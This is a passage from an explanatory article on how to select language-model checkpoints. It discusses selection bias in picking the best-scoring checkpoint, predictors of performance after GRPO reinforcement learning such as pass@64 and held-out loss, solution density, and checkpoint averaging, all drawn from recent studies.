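| HellaSwag (continuations) | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74% → 95% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89% → 92% |
| PIQA (physical knowledge) | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73% → 73% |

Loss helps most on tasks that small models can hardly do. But the paper defines decision accuracy using the same measure to rank both the small and the large models, so the last column shows only that rankings by loss are more stable across model sizes. Those rankings may still differ from rankings by accuracy.

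Averaging the scores of a run's last few checkpoints also reduced the noise. When Heineman and colleagues did this for both the small and large models, decision accuracy on the average of all 30 benchmarks rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared two ways of starting pretraining in 12 settings. In five or six of them, averaging scores over the second half of training reversed which method looked better on BLiMP, a grammar test, compared with using the last checkpoint alone.

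### The best score is usually too high

If a model answers a share p of n independent prompts correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 60% accuracy on 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. If a developer tests ten equally good checkpoints and picks the one with the highest score, that score will overstate the checkpoint's accuracy by about 5 points on average, because the highest of ten independent, normally distributed errors averages 1.54 standard errors above zero. With 2,000 prompts, the bias would still be 1.7 points.

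Checkpoints from the same run tend to get the same questions right, which makes the bias smaller. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.8 would reduce it from 5.3 points to 2.4.

Chang and colleagues measured this bias in 75 fine-tuning runs. In each run, they used half of the test questions to pick the most accurate checkpoint. On those questions, the chosen checkpoints beat the final ones by an average of 1.33 percentage points. On the other half, the average lead was 0.05 points, so nearly all the apparent gain came from chance.

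They also compared several ways of choosing a checkpoint with a separate validation set of about 300 examples. In 60 mathematics runs, choosing by accuracy gave a test score 0.71 points higher than choosing by validation loss, but only 0.01 points higher than always keeping the final checkpoint (95% confidence interval −0.33 to +0.35). Results for common-sense questions were similar, and on both kinds of task the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss did worse than the final ones.

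One of the methods, which needs no correct answers, finds the most common answer to each question across all the checkpoints and keeps the checkpoint that agrees with these answers most often. This did about as well as choosing by accuracy, but it also wasn't clearly better than keeping the final checkpoint.

Keeping the last checkpoint is a sensible default for short runs like these, of 249 to 756 updates, where the models are trained and tested on the same kinds of problem. It would have been a bad choice for O'Neill's customer support model, which lost much of its ability to follow explicit instructions in later epochs.

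Selection bias can also affect published results. *ASIL* (2026) describes a system that lets AI agents operate software through structured commands. It selects the best of six checkpoints by score on 380 tasks and reports a score of 80.4 on the same tasks. If all six checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would look about 2.6 points better than it is. The actual bias is probably smaller because the checkpoints share errors, but measuring it would require testing on new tasks.

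### Choosing a starting point for reinforcement learning

Many developers pick the SFT checkpoint with the highest benchmark score and then train it with reinforcement learning. To test this practice, Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and evaluated them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score.

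One reason is that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method they used, learns by comparing answers to the same problem. The model writes several answers, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from.

Suppose models A and B both have a pass@1 of 30%. A always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, while B solves every problem 30% of the time. In groups of eight answers to the same problem, A's answers are either all correct or all wrong, so it learns nothing. About 94% of B's groups contain both correct and wrong answers, so B can improve on nearly every problem. Their pass@64 scores differ, at 30% for A and almost 100% for B.

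Kang and colleagues compared pass@1, pass@64 and the loss on held-out worked solutions as predictors of the final ranking. These are the rank correlations between the predicted and actual results, where 1 is a perfect match:

| What varied in SFT | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
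| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is a fair way to compare models only when they were trained on the same kind of data. A model trained on short solutions will have a low loss on short solutions, whatever its ability, so the researchers didn't use loss to compare different selections of examples. Training on the shortest examples raised scores quickly during SFT but led to worse results after reinforcement learning than training on a random selection.

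They recommend first ruling out models that have both a low score and a high held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. These results cover only mathematics and GRPO. The predictors are also useful only when final scores really differ. For Qwen3-4B, the final scores were nearly the same whatever SFT the model had received, so the table omits it. When sampling several attempts per prompt would take too much compute, the tournament method from coverage theory is a possible alternative, since it needs only the probabilities each checkpoint assigns to held-out answers.

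Other researchers have found the same problem with choosing by SFT score. Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculated how much feedback GRPO gets from a problem. If the model solves it with probability p and writes g answers, the rewards within a group have an expected variance of

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g.

For groups of eight, this is 0.22 when p is 0.5 but only 0.009 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B with SFT for between 1 and 5.8 epochs. The best pass@10 it reached in reinforcement learning fell steadily with more epochs, from 80.6% to 48.1%, and the checkpoints that scored higher before reinforcement learning tended to do worse after it. A second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, showed no such reversal. *SignalReasoner* (2026), which trained a model for mathematics about wireless signals, also got noticeably worse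 results when it started reinforcement learning from the final SFT checkpoint, and switched to an earlier one.

Differences from pretraining can stay hidden until preference training or reinforcement learning. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six versions of a partly pretrained model that differed only in their last 500 million training tokens. After identical SFT, they scored within about one point of each other on tests of instruction following, refusal and general ability. The same preference training or reinforcement learning then gave them very different results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a similar case in two pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2. Both scored 3.5% on mathematics problems, but their best results after reinforcement learning were 8.5% for the earlier checkpoint and 55.0% for the later. When candidates look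 equal, a short trial of the next training stage may be the only way to tell them apart.

Predicting which problems a model will learn to solve is harder than ranking models. Duan studied 18 post-training runs of two small base models, looking at problems that the base models rarely solved. Different runs of the same base model largely agreed on which problems improved. But measures available before training, including the base model's success rate and the probability it gave to correct solutions, explained only 30% of the predictable variation for one base model and 24% for the other. The gains of a single checkpoint that someone else had already trained from the same base model predicted these improvements better.

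### Solution density

Another way to judge a starting point is to change its weights at random and see how often it gets better at a task. In *Neural Thickets* (2026), Gan and Isola add random noise to all the weights of a pretrained model, test the changed model and repeat. They found that the solution density, roughly the share of changed models that do better on the task than the original, is low around small models and high around large ones.

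*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the method to 18 models. It created 300 variants of each with different amounts of noise, kept the 20 that scored best on one set of questions and retested them on another set. The second test is essential because, even if all 300 variants were equally good, an independent error of 3.5 points in each score would make the best 20 look almost 7 points better than they are. On GSM8K, improvements survived the second test in 12 of the models. For three other behaviours, no improvement survived in any model. The paper's explanation is that a random change can produce a behaviour only if a wide region of nearby weights produces it.

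A checkpoint should be easier to post-train if it has a high density of good solutions nearby, meaning that many small changes to its weights would improve it. The noise test in Springer's overtraining experiments measured nearly the opposite, which is how much random changes damage a model. Comparisons between different models don't show that density can identify the best checkpoint within one run, where the differences are much smaller. Measuring density also takes a lot of compute. Testing 300 variants on 200 prompts requires 60,000 answers per checkpoint, while pass@64 requires 12,800 for the same prompts.

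### What developers do in practice

Developers test checkpoints throughout pretraining, partly to catch failures early. Heineman and colleagues, who work at OLMo's developer, tested the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 models at four sizes, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Such tests can also help developers choose a checkpoint for post-training, as Wen and colleagues found with their tests of superficial patterns in OLMo 3.

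When the learning rate stays constant until late in pretraining, as it did for SmolLM3, scores from the constant phase underestimate how well a checkpoint could perform after the rate is lowered. Lowering the learning rate over a short additional run from each checkpoint, as Shen and colleagues did, makes the comparison fairer but requires extra training.

Checkpoint averaging is an alternative that takes less compute. It averages each weight across several checkpoints from the same run. Suppose a weight fluctuates around its best value with variance v, and the loss has second derivative h with respect to that weight. The fluctuation adds ½hv to the expected loss. Averaging k checkpoints with independent fluctuations reduces this to ½hv/k, so four checkpoints remove three quarters of the added loss. Averaging helps less when the checkpoints are close together in training, because their fluctuations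 are similar. If the best value is still moving, the average lags behind it.

*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* found that averaging the weights of checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase produced better models, at sizes from hundreds of millions to more than 100 billion parameters. A developer could also use the averaged model to estimate how much the original would gain when its learning rate fell, without running that final phase. Heineman and colleagues averaged benchmark scores instead, which gives a steadier measurement of existing models but doesn't produce a new one.

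Fine-tuning projects often use loss as only one signal among several. *Paritok-4B* (2026) describes a model that shortens the text a coding agent has to read, and compares its last five checkpoints on 100 held-out items. The final checkpoint matched the teacher model's wording best but shortened the text least. The developers released an earlier checkpoint, the only one to pass all four tests on real workloads. A hundred items and four tests are weak evidence for small differences, but the tests covered the job the model would do. *Puro-2B* (2026), which describes a low-cost open model, compares two pretraining recipes on base-model benchmarks, then again after identical fine-tuning to check whether the choice of recipe still mattered.

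### When to use validation loss

Validation loss is usually the best measure for comparing pretraining runs that share a corpus and tokenizer, especially when the models are too small to do well on difficult tasks. It is also the right measure when an application uses the model's probabilities directly, as in compressing text or ranking possible transcripts of a recording.

Validation loss also works well for choosing fine-tuning settings on a fixed dataset. O'Neill and colleagues used it to derive a rule for setting the learning rate in ordinary models, then tested the rule on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token. The rule still worked, and the model's validation loss was about what they would expect from an ordinary model with 8.5 billion parameters. Because they judged the rule by validation loss, the test doesn't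 show whether the learning rates it sets also lead to the best answers.

Loss can even rank models from different developers if the held-out text is close enough to the task. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) measured three base models' loss on the decisive actions in recorded coding sessions, then gave all three the same fine-tuning. The losses were 0.149, 0.100 and 0.092 bits per byte, and the fine-tuned models solved 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. The models with lower loss solved more problems, but a random ranking of three models would match the final order one time in six.
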